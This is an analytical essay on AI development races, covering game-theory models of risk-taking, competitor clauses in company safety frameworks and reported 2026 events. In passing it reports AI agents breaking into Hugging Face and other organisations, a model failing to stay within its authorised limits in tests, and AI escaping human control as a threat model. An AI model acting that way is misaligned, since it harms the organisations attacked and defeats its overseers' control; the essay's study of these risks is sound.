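Suppose one of the two players thinks the danger rises only half as steeply as the other thinks. The less worried player will go twice as high before it believes the risk has reached 6.7 percent. The more worried player sees the same level as a 13.3 percent risk and would much prefer to be lower. But if it stays at half its rival's level, it wins only one time in nine, and by its own estimate its expected value is −0.12, compared with −0.09 if it matches its rival. So it matches, and both run a risk that the more worried player considers twice as high as the risk two players as worried as itself would have accepted.

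Optimism and ambition have the same effect here. If both players agreed about the danger but one of them valued winning at about 0.23 instead of 0.1, they would also settle at 13.3 percent. An outside observer could not tell from their conduct whether optimism or ambition was the cause.

A larger disagreement has a larger effect. If the optimist thinks the danger is only a quarter as steep as the worried player thinks it is, the worried player estimates the risk at 27 percent. If they disagreed as strongly as the two sides in the adversarial collaboration, the optimist would go to the highest possible level and the worried player would follow.

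The players may also misjudge each other, and in this model even a tiny mistake can be ruinous. Suppose both are at the 6.7 percent level, but each believes the other is at 7 percent. Each can then move up to 7 percent and think it has added nothing to the danger. If each always believes the other is slightly less restrained than itself, they will repeat this until they reach the highest level, because no lower level is stable. By contrast, in the two-developer race described earlier, a bias of 10 points raised the risk from 20 to 30 percent and no further.

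A small mistake in the other direction makes the players safer. If each always believes that the other is slightly more restrained than itself, each thinks that it alone is setting the danger. Each then holds back whenever the risk is above 6.7 percent, so the risk falls to about that level even if it starts much higher. The model shouldn't be taken literally, because such a small error changes the result so much. This sensitivity comes from the assumption that a player adds no danger until it passes its rival.

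### Whether only the worst developer counts

That assumption is reasonable if the danger lies in the technology itself, as it did with the atmosphere. If AI always escapes human control above some level of capability, the second company to build it adds nothing to the risk. But in many kinds of accident, each company adds its own risk. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations in 2026, each company's own tests and safeguards had failed, and one company's failure did not make another's harmless.

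Alternatively, each system could have an independent chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows what the worried player expects in each case if its rival is running a 13.3 percent risk.

| What the worried player does | Its expected payoff if only the worst developer counts | Its expected payoff if each system adds its own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no risk and loses | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Takes half its rival's risk | −0.12 | −0.18 |
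| Matches its rival | −0.09 | −0.21 |

If the risks are independent, matching the less worried rival raises the total chance of catastrophe from 13 to 25 percent, and the worried player does best to give up the race. So unless the prize is larger or the contest more decisive, the least worried developer can lead the others to take more risk only to the extent that their systems would fail for the same reason. In practice the risks are probably partly shared, since AI companies use similar methods but test and guard their systems differently.

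Polborn also finds that the risk is highest with two competitors, provided that even the player who values winning most would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. In the example with a prize of 0.1 and a decisiveness of 3, the risk falls from 6.7 percent with two players to 6.1 percent with three and 4.5 percent with five. With many rivals, a small increase in *x* is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the player. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gave the opposite result for teams that don't know anyone's capability.

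Polborn's result gives little reason to welcome new AI companies, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very optimistic, as in the unilateralist's curse. If just one of the five players thought the danger was a third less steep than the others did, the others would estimate the risk at 6.7 percent, the same as with two players.

Loosening restrictions is also free in the model. Polborn notes that if *x* were a costly investment, players that cared much less about winning might stay below the maximum. Building the most advanced AI costs billions of dollars, so a worried developer may decide to spend less and fall behind.

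### A rival that might never hold back

The careful players in Polborn's model react to a rival that really is less careful, but the mere possibility of such a rival may be enough to cause a reaction. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two countries that each decide whether to buy new weapons. Both would nearly always be happiest if neither did. But each would rather be armed if the other is, and there is a small chance that a country is the type that arms no matter what. Neither country knows the other's type.

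An example with invented numbers shows how this can end badly. Each country's cost of arming is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10, and only that country knows it. A country gains 0.5 if it is armed and its rival is not, and loses 12 if it is unarmed and its rival is armed. There is a 5 percent chance that a country's cost is below 0.5, in which case it will arm whatever its rival does.

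A country with a cost of 1 would not arm against a rival it knew to be peaceful, but a 5 percent chance of losing 12 is enough to make it arm. So all countries with costs up to about 1.1 arm, which raises the chance that any given rival arms to 11 percent. That leads countries with costs up to 1.7 to arm too. The chance keeps rising, to 17 percent, then 25, then 34, until every country arms, even those with a cost of 10.

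The spiral can stop before every country arms. If the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival were 8 instead of 12, it would stop with 20 percent of countries arming. Baliga and Sjöström also show that if countries committed to arming are rare enough, the two countries can nearly always avoid the arms race by talking to each other first, even though nothing forces them to tell the truth.

In an AI race, a developer that sees no danger would be the equivalent of the committed armer. Other developers could start racing just because they think a rival might be like this and know that their rivals might think the same of them. A slight self-serving bias that made each developer a little too suspicious of the others could then start a race even if all of them were cautious.

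The comparison is seriously limited because an AI developer that hurries adds to a danger it shares, which gives it a reason to hold back. The countries in this game have no such reason, since arming brings them only expense and trouble. The comparison also requires the developer to expect a heavy loss from falling behind, but a company with other products may survive second place quite well.

### The models and the companies

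The argument that the least worried developer sets the level of risk for everyone is mostly theoretical. The surveys show that experts disagree, but no one has tested the unilateralist's curse, Polborn's model, or Baliga and Sjöström's model on AI companies.

The strict version of Polborn's model, which implies that all developers end up equally unrestrained, fits companies' behavior poorly. Outside safety ratings of the companies differ widely, though their actual restraint could be more alike than their published policies. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is stronger evidence against the strict version, because a company that always gained by matching its least careful rival would not have delayed.

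A weaker version could still be true, in which a careless rival leads the others to accept somewhat more risk, though not as much as the rival does. The AI race experiment doesn't settle this, because the experimenters did not set out to vary how dangerous each participant thought the technology was. A better test would compare how long the more careful companies spent testing their models before a less worried competitor caught up with them with how long they spent afterward. Those companies would first have to publish when they started and finished testing.

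## Company safety policies that measure risk against competitors

Several leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that allow them to take less care if a rival is careless. These frameworks set out which safeguards a company requires at each level of AI capability, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, or protection against the theft of a model. Under some frameworks, a company may weaken its safeguards if a competitor has an equally capable system that lacks them. To use such a rule, the company has to judge how dangerous its rival is, so a biased judgement could directly change how much risk it accepts.

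### Marginal risk and its baselines

A company can assess a model by its absolute risk, meaning the total chance of harm, or by its marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can reliably estimate absolute risk. It is easier to test whether people plan a dangerous experiment better with a model than with only a search engine.

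A company can measure the risk its model adds by comparing the model with a search engine, human experts, the AI available in some earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's. The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 1 percent with the AI of 2023, and a new model would raise it to 5 percent on its own. Measured against 2023, the new model's marginal risk is 4 percentage points. But if a rival's model has already raised the chance to 5 percent, the new one might add only half a percentage point.

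Both figures are correct. The first is more useful to someone judging how dangerous the technology has become, and the second to a company deciding whether to release its model, provided that the rival's model will stay available whatever the company does.

Companies in other industries rarely justify taking less care by pointing to a competitor. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest precedent they mention is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI companies.

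### What the frameworks allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. The count is generous because it includes implicit references. Amazon asks only whether its model helps an attacker more than "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include a rival's model. Microsoft compares its models with openly downloadable ones. Neither company makes its own safeguards depend on how good a rival's safeguards are.

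Meta's framework does not mention rivals' safeguards either. Under its definition, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies each had a model that could help terrorists cause the same catastrophe, neither model would reach the threshold, because the terrorists could use the other one. It is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

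Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more explicit in their 2025 frameworks.

| Framework | What has to happen | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
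| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that area | Confirm the facts rigorously, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | Adjust its recommended level of security | None in the clause itself |

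Anthropic's clause, added in October 2024, was the easiest to trigger because the company could act on a forecast of what a rival was about to do. Its original 2023 policy mentioned loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, had no such clause. The company added one in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism. But OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions of the three. The company promised that if it loosened its safeguards in response to a rival, it would publicly acknowledge the change and keep them "at a level more protective" than the rival's.

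Google DeepMind's clause is narrower, mainly covering protection against theft. In February 2025, the company wrote that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The September version omitted that line but still described some measures as effective only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

### The 2026 revisions

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. It had described the old version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what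 it thinks the whole industry should do. The company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard on its own.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says its earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That overstates the change, since the 2025 version already allowed the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival.

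In the appendix, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such AI, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. It also commits to making a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguards when this costs no more than it cost the rival, though not necessarily to delaying anything.

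Under these commitments, competitors are a reason to take more care, but there is a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all close to building such a model, and two of the rivals have excellent safeguards while the third has poor ones. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and not all its competitors are safe, so neither commitment to delay applies. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from delaying, much as the most reckless player sets the level in Polborn's model.

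The policy does not require Anthropic to go ahead in that situation. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks it appropriate. Its decision in November to delay training its next model shows that it is willing to give up some time.

Anthropic and OpenAI also put the burden of proof on opposite sides. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards only after confirming that a rival's are weaker, so it has to keep them in place if it can't find out. Anthropic has to match its competitors only if it has strong evidence that they are safe, and without that evidence the commitment doesn't apply. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its best judgement. Under its policy, not knowing whether rivals are safe can therefore have the same effect as believing they are unsafe.

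Anthropic's new policy makes it harder to use a rival as an excuse without anyone noticing. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it considers the absolute risk from AI across the industry high, but justifies going ahead partly because its own systems add little to that risk, it must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. When this argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

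OpenAI's policy is less settled. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

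On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update when it declared a model Critical for hacking ability. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new framework, so the clause about competitors probably remained in force into November. It is unclear whether the rewritten version will keep it.

### Whether any company has used a clause

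No company seems to have publicly invoked one of these clauses, but that is weak evidence that none has done so. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, so the public should find out if it happens. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

Under the other frameworks, comparisons with competitors could influence decisions without leaving a public trace. If Meta concluded that a model was not critical because a rival's would do the same harm, it would make that comparison within an ordinary assessment, and outsiders would see only that the model was rated below the threshold. A company might also delay a costly new safeguard because no competitor has it, without lowering its existing standards.

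OpenAI's known changes in the months after the 2026 incidents tightened its safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes network isolation, continuous security testing and a system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. A company that takes on this much overhead while its rivals do not has a good reason to look at what they are doing.

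### The case for the clauses

The companies have a reasonable argument. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unguarded model, a filter on an equally capable model protects hardly anyone, costs money, and sometimes blocks legitimate scientists. The argument is strongest when anyone can download the rival's model, because nobody can take it back or add safeguards to every copy.

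Anthropic's 2025 clause justified lower safeguards on the ground that the increase in risk "attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's clause uses similar reasoning, that a careless rival would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. No company's framework gives competition as a reason, though Williams and colleagues think companies may also worry that strict safeguards put them at a disadvantage. The researchers note that a reputation for safety can also help a company attract customers and staff.

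Anthropic's 2026 argument against pausing unilaterally works only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead, and self-serving bias is most likely when Anthropic makes that comparison. The argument about the terrorist requires only that another model be equally capable and less protected, so it doesn't depend on comparing the companies' character.

A company may not be excused even if it can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues compare AI companies to the owners of five asbestos mines who all employed the same worker. Exposure at any two of the mines would have caused his cancer, so each owner can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that introduced a safeguard and then removed it might be in an even weaker legal position, because it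 could hardly claim not to have foreseen the danger.

### Three judgements about a rival

Before lowering its safeguards, a company has to establish that its rival's model is dangerously capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add little to the total risk. Each of these is hard to establish, even for an unbiased company.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that would require them. Judging a competitor's model is harder, since the public information may be incomplete, rest on different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. A company that believes a rival's marketing could wrongly conclude that a dangerous capability is already available.

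Self-serving bias could affect this first judgement in either direction. People who like to think their own company builds the best models would tend to underrate a rival's, which would keep their safeguards in place. But people who want permission to drop an expensive safeguard would find it convenient to believe the rival has caught up. The experiments on court cases suggest that a person's role can shape how they read ambiguous evidence, but don't show which motive would be stronger here.

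Both motives make a company more likely to underestimate its rival's safeguards. Companies keep some of their safeguards secret, and a rival testing a finished model cannot see everything its developer did beforehand. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well, and someone who knows their own company's method in detail could easily mistake the unfamiliar one for a weaker one. Williams and colleagues warn that biased companies might "overestimate the effectiveness of their own safety measures or underestimate those of their competitors", and that competitive pressure could reinforce this.

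Their warning is an inference, and they offer no example of a company making the mistake. It fits the evidence that people rate themselves above their peers, especially on moral traits, though nobody has tested for this bias in the people who assess safeguards at AI companies. Companies also seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring even their own safeguards, which may be the more practical problem, because a biased assessment would be hard to prove wrong without an agreed measure.

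The last judgement, about total risk, depends on the kind of danger. For deliberate misuse, lowering safeguards is harmless only if attackers know about the rival's unguarded model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both models. If eight out of ten attackers would find the rival's model anyway, the filter on a better-known model still stops the other two. For accidents such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the harm however bad the first one is.

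The companies' argument is weakest when the danger is that an AI system escapes human control. Williams and colleagues consider a model with a 1 percent chance of causing this. Adding a second model like it would raise the total risk to 1.99 percent, nearly doubling it, if the two risks are independent. The total would stay at 1 percent only if both models would fail in exactly the same circumstances. It could also more than double, because escaped systems might exchange code or reinforce one another's harmful behaviour.

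A company could describe that second model as adding a single percentage point or as doubling the danger. Anthropic's 2025 clause allowed a "small" increase and OpenAI's clause rules out a "meaningful" one, but neither defined the word with a number, so the company that would benefit from lower safeguards also decides what counts as small. It could choose the more flattering description without saying anything false, much as the teachers' unions and school boards picked convenient districts for comparison.

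Anthropic's current definition of marginal risk analysis, which refers to the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems, raises a related difficulty. Anthropic cannot avoid the risk posed by a model that anyone can download. But if rivals decide how careful to be partly by watching Anthropic, some of the risk they pose is a response to Anthropic's choices, and treating it as fixed would make Anthropic's contribution look too small.

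### Sudden and gradual erosion

If one company released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the release might meet the conditions for lowering safeguards in several frameworks at once. The other companies could then quickly lower theirs to avoid a disadvantage. Williams and colleagues think this is possible unless a government steps in, because when competitors set the baseline, the least responsible company decides the standard for the industry.

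OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would prevent the worst of this if every company made the same promise and judged the others correctly. Suppose two companies each block 90 percent of dangerous requests. Neither may lower its rate, since it would then be less protective than the other. If a third company blocks 50 percent, the first two could drop only to perhaps 55 percent.

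The promise works much less well if the companies underrate each other. Suppose each of the first two thinks the other blocks 10 percentage points less than it really does, and wants to stay 5 points above it. The first believes its rival is at 80 and lowers its own rate from 90 to 85. The second believes the first is now at 75 and goes down to 80. The first then goes to 75, the second to 70, and so on, while both believe they have kept their promise. OpenAI's other conditions are meant to prevent this, particularly the requirements to confirm the rival's weakness and to share evidence. But OpenAI could discover that it had misjudged a rival only if the rival shared evidence too.

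Safety standards can erode gradually even if no company is reckless or misjudges a risk. If six companies each make one change a year that adds half a percentage point of risk, each change may look acceptable, but the total rises by 12 percentage points in four years. A company that compares each new model with those already on the market will miss most of this increase, because the earlier changes have become part of the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to such "risk creep".

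A fixed baseline would reveal the accumulation. Anthropic uses one in part of its policy to judge whether a model makes new biological or chemical weapons easier to build. The comparison is with, for example, a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so a rival's later release cannot make a model look safer. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models, but it may still go ahead after doing so. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the safety goals the company publishes alongside the policy are not hard commitments either.

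## Whether bias, competition or disagreement explains the risk taken

A developer that cuts its testing time may have misjudged its rivals. It may instead have judged them correctly and see no way to slow down without losing, or it may think that the danger is small or the benefits are worth the risk. Shulman's account allows for all three possibilities, but Barnett thought the last explained most of what AI companies do.

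### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations predict that developers will hurry, so a developer's haste doesn't show which is right. They make different predictions about what a developer would do if its circumstances changed.

| Question | Developers misjudge rivals | Competition traps them | They see little danger or large benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would they do if someone proved that rivals were careful? | Take less risk | Carry on, since they knew already | Carry on |
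| Would they back a rule that slowed everyone equally? | Yes, if they trusted rivals to obey it | Yes | No |
| How fast would they go without rivals? | More slowly | More slowly | About as fast as now |
| How would their estimates of rivals' risk compare with a neutral expert's? | Higher | About the same | Possibly lower, for themselves as well |

A developer's opposition to a common rule can be misleading on its own, because a developer that wrongly expects its rivals to cheat might oppose the rule and look like one that sees no danger. The explanations can also be true together. One developer may hurry because it is optimistic, and another to avoid falling behind the first.

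### Racing without misjudging anyone

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show how firms could race towards an outcome they all expect to be bad, even if each judges the others correctly. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

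In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first, yet the firms still race. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists who built the model, explained in an article by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

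Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −2 to every firm, and any firm's AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing one. Building AGI then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is certain to build AGI unless the firm gets there first, the firm can expect −0.8 if it stays out and −0.5 if it races with an even chance of winning, so it races. Both firms would be better off if neither built AGI, since each would then get 0.

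Neither firm in this example thinks the other is more dangerous than itself. A company in this position could keep building AI while sincerely warning that it might kill everyone, which is the behaviour Shulman set out to explain. Self-serving bias could make things worse, but the race would happen even without it.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that limiting AI companies' resources always makes them safer. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on danger depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make a race between a few firms safer, because the firms then have enough for both safety and speed. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

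It isn't clear whether the AI industry is above or below the critical number. That depends on how much the leading firms would gain from AGI and how likely a catastrophe is, which experts disagree widely about. Even the claim that more rivals mean more danger depends on the model. Polborn, who worked on this model, found in his own earlier model from 2025 that the danger was usually highest with two competitors.

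### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

The payoffs in Tan's model, which first appeared in December 2025, show why the size of a shared catastrophe would not deter two states from deploying AGI. Deploying costs *I*, a working AGI is worth *V*, and the system is safe with probability *π*. The state that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. A catastrophe costs each state *D*. The two payoffs are

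Going first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Going second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The term with *D* is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

Suppose deployment costs 1, the winner takes everything, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe and each state loses 10 in a catastrophe. A state prefers deploying first to letting the other do so if AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Within it, each state deploys at an expected loss because the alternative is to let the other deploy. If each state lost 20 in a catastrophe instead, the first threshold would stay at 1.25 and the second would rise to 6.25, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

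This result requires equal losses, equally safe systems, and a state that expects its rival to deploy at once if it holds back. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race. In that model, both states can stably hold back if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the gain from going first.

Tan's own formula for safety shows how much this last assumption matters. The chance that a system is safe grows with the time *τ* spent on research, as 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*). If *λ* is 0.2 per year, the chance of catastrophe is 37 percent after five years and 30 percent after six. If both states waited the extra year, each state's expected loss would fall by about 0.7 if *D*, the loss from a catastrophe, is 10, and by about 1.3 if *D* is 20. So *D* matters a great deal in deciding whether to wait together, and is irrelevant only to a state that no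 longer expects the other to wait.

Fudenberg and Koh make no such assumption, and in their model the danger restrains firms. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while the safe level of capability gradually rises. The danger grows with how far the leading firm's capability exceeds that level. In one pattern of play, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader gets a certain distance above the safe level and then pauses until either the safe level or its rival catches up. According to Gan's summary of their results, firms race forever when risk is low but not when it is high, and pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

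Tan's model predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a small warning shot that partly tests this prediction. Afterwards OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and Anthropic later delayed its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are short, and the attack killed nobody, so they don't refute the model. But they suggest that developers don't expect to lose everything to a rival the moment they slow down.

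### Barnett's case for disagreement

In the thread below Sharpe's post, Barnett argued that competition adds less to the danger than Shulman thought. The heads of AI companies would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, and they would also enjoy the longer lives and higher incomes that AI might bring, so their private interests include much of what matters to society. If they go ahead anyway, the most likely reason is that they think the danger is lower than their critics do, or value the benefits more.

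Barnett didn't deny that competition speeds up AI development, and he accepted that being slightly ahead can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy. But he claimed that the best pace for society is not much slower than the actual one. He pointed out that export controls, tariffs and regulation push in the other direction by slowing AI down, and that the politicians behind them get the credit while everyone shares the cost.

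He also thought Musk was unusual in fearing what rivals would do with power. Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft seemed to him more like ordinary chief executives who want profits and market share. Shulman largely agreed, and added that most such executives don't believe AGI is coming. If Shulman is right about that, disagreement explains their behaviour quite well, and the dispute is mainly about the companies whose leaders do believe it.

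Shulman's answer for those companies was that a developer counts "only the increment of risk over their competitor", not the whole risk it takes with the world. Suppose a rival's system would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a developer's own would have a 22 percent chance. If one of them is going to build it, the developer weighs 2 percentage points of risk against everything it would gain by winning, although everyone will face a 22 percent risk if it wins. Barnett's argument works for someone deciding whether the world should have AI at all, but few developers think that decision is theirs to make.

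Sharing the harm is also not enough to align private and public interests, because the developer may gain more from success than other people do. An ordinary person who values success with AI at a fifth of what they would lose by dying would accept a risk of up to 0.2/1.2, or about 17 percent. A chief executive who also gains wealth and power worth another three tenths of that loss would accept up to 0.5/1.5, or about 33 percent. They would accept different risks even if both would die in the same catastrophe and both judged its probability correctly.

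The gap between private and public interests therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes only to the winner. Barnett stressed that higher incomes and medical breakthroughs would be widely shared, whichever lab came first. Under Tan's formulas, with the numbers used before, the best rule for the two states together is to deploy only if AGI is worth more than 6.25, but competition makes them deploy at 1.25. If the loser gets half the value, neither state gains by going first, and each would deploy only above 7.5, which is slightly more cautious than the best rule.

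Medicine and income may well be shared in this way, but market share and military power, which Shulman had in mind, are not. These also matter more to a company in danger of bankruptcy, or a government that fears its rival, than to the public.

### Calls for a slower pace

Barnett proposed a test of his view. If AI companies wanted everyone to slow down and felt forced to keep up, they would lobby for slower progress internationally while moving as fast as they could themselves. In May 2025 he knew of no such lobbying and took this as a sign that the companies did not want a slowdown.

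By the autumn of 2026 several companies were asking for something close to it. Anthropic wrote in June that slowing down would be good, provided less cautious developers didn't catch up. In September Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed with him and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). A few days earlier OpenAI had asked for binding national regulation, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

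Some employees went further, from Coxon with his public resignation to Zarkesh, who later urged Amodei and Altman to sit down and talk.

By Barnett's test, this supports the view that competition traps Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't show that competition traps the whole industry. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). A developer that thought the danger was manageable would say roughly the same.

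The companies kept going in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). By the end of the month OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new investment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026), and Anthropic's share sale in November raised much more. A company trapped by competition would do the same, as Barnett said when he proposed the test, so these actions don't show that the calls were insincere.

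A more serious objection is that the calls protect the market position of the companies that make them. If everyone slows down, whoever is ahead stays ahead, and complicated rules are harder for small newcomers to follow. Karpf's point that Anthropic was ahead at the time and Sacks's accusation about regulation are both versions of this objection.

This explanation fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. A company that has fallen behind would normally oppose a freeze that kept it behind, so Altman's agreement is harder to explain this way. He may have agreed because doing so was good publicity and committed him to little. Both companies would also benefit from rules that kept out new competitors.

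Ethan Bueno de Mesquita offers another reading in the UChicago Harris article. Firms may support industry-wide rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A firm that calls for a slower pace for this reason is acting in its own interest, but it could also be sincere. It isn't trying to harm its competitors, who may want the same rules.

A better test of motive would be whether a company supports a rule that puts it at a disadvantage to its rivals, such as a limit that binds the leader first. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditing, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Signing it is not such a test, because a company can sign an accord like this whatever it believes about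 its rivals or the danger.

Delays that a company imposes on itself are stronger evidence, though they fit none of the three explanations neatly. OpenAI shelved a model planned for October after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A developer would be unlikely to do this if it saw little danger, or if it believed that every week of delay helped a more dangerous rival win.

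The trap could still be real but easier to escape than in Tan's model. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Anthropic's six-week delay might have been partly an attempt to do this. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives less reason for hope, because the firm that is behind uses the leader's pause to catch up. Six weeks is too short to tell which model describes the real companies better.

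### People playing an AI race

In real companies, bias, competition and disagreement occur together, but an experiment can hold some of them fixed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited 471 people online, of whom 338 were included in the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

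The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

People who understand such a game perfectly still have a strong temptation to choose unsafe development. If both players choose safe development for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe development just once, that player wins the race and stands to get 110.4 points. The chance of losing those points is only 10 percent even in the group with the highest risk, so the player can expect about 99 points, while the other gets 8.6.

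The experimenters found no difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, which was the comparison they had planned. Participants in both groups chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time. In a group the experimenters added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, participants did so 64 percent of the time. Participants' choices among gambles of varying risk before the race did not predict how they played.

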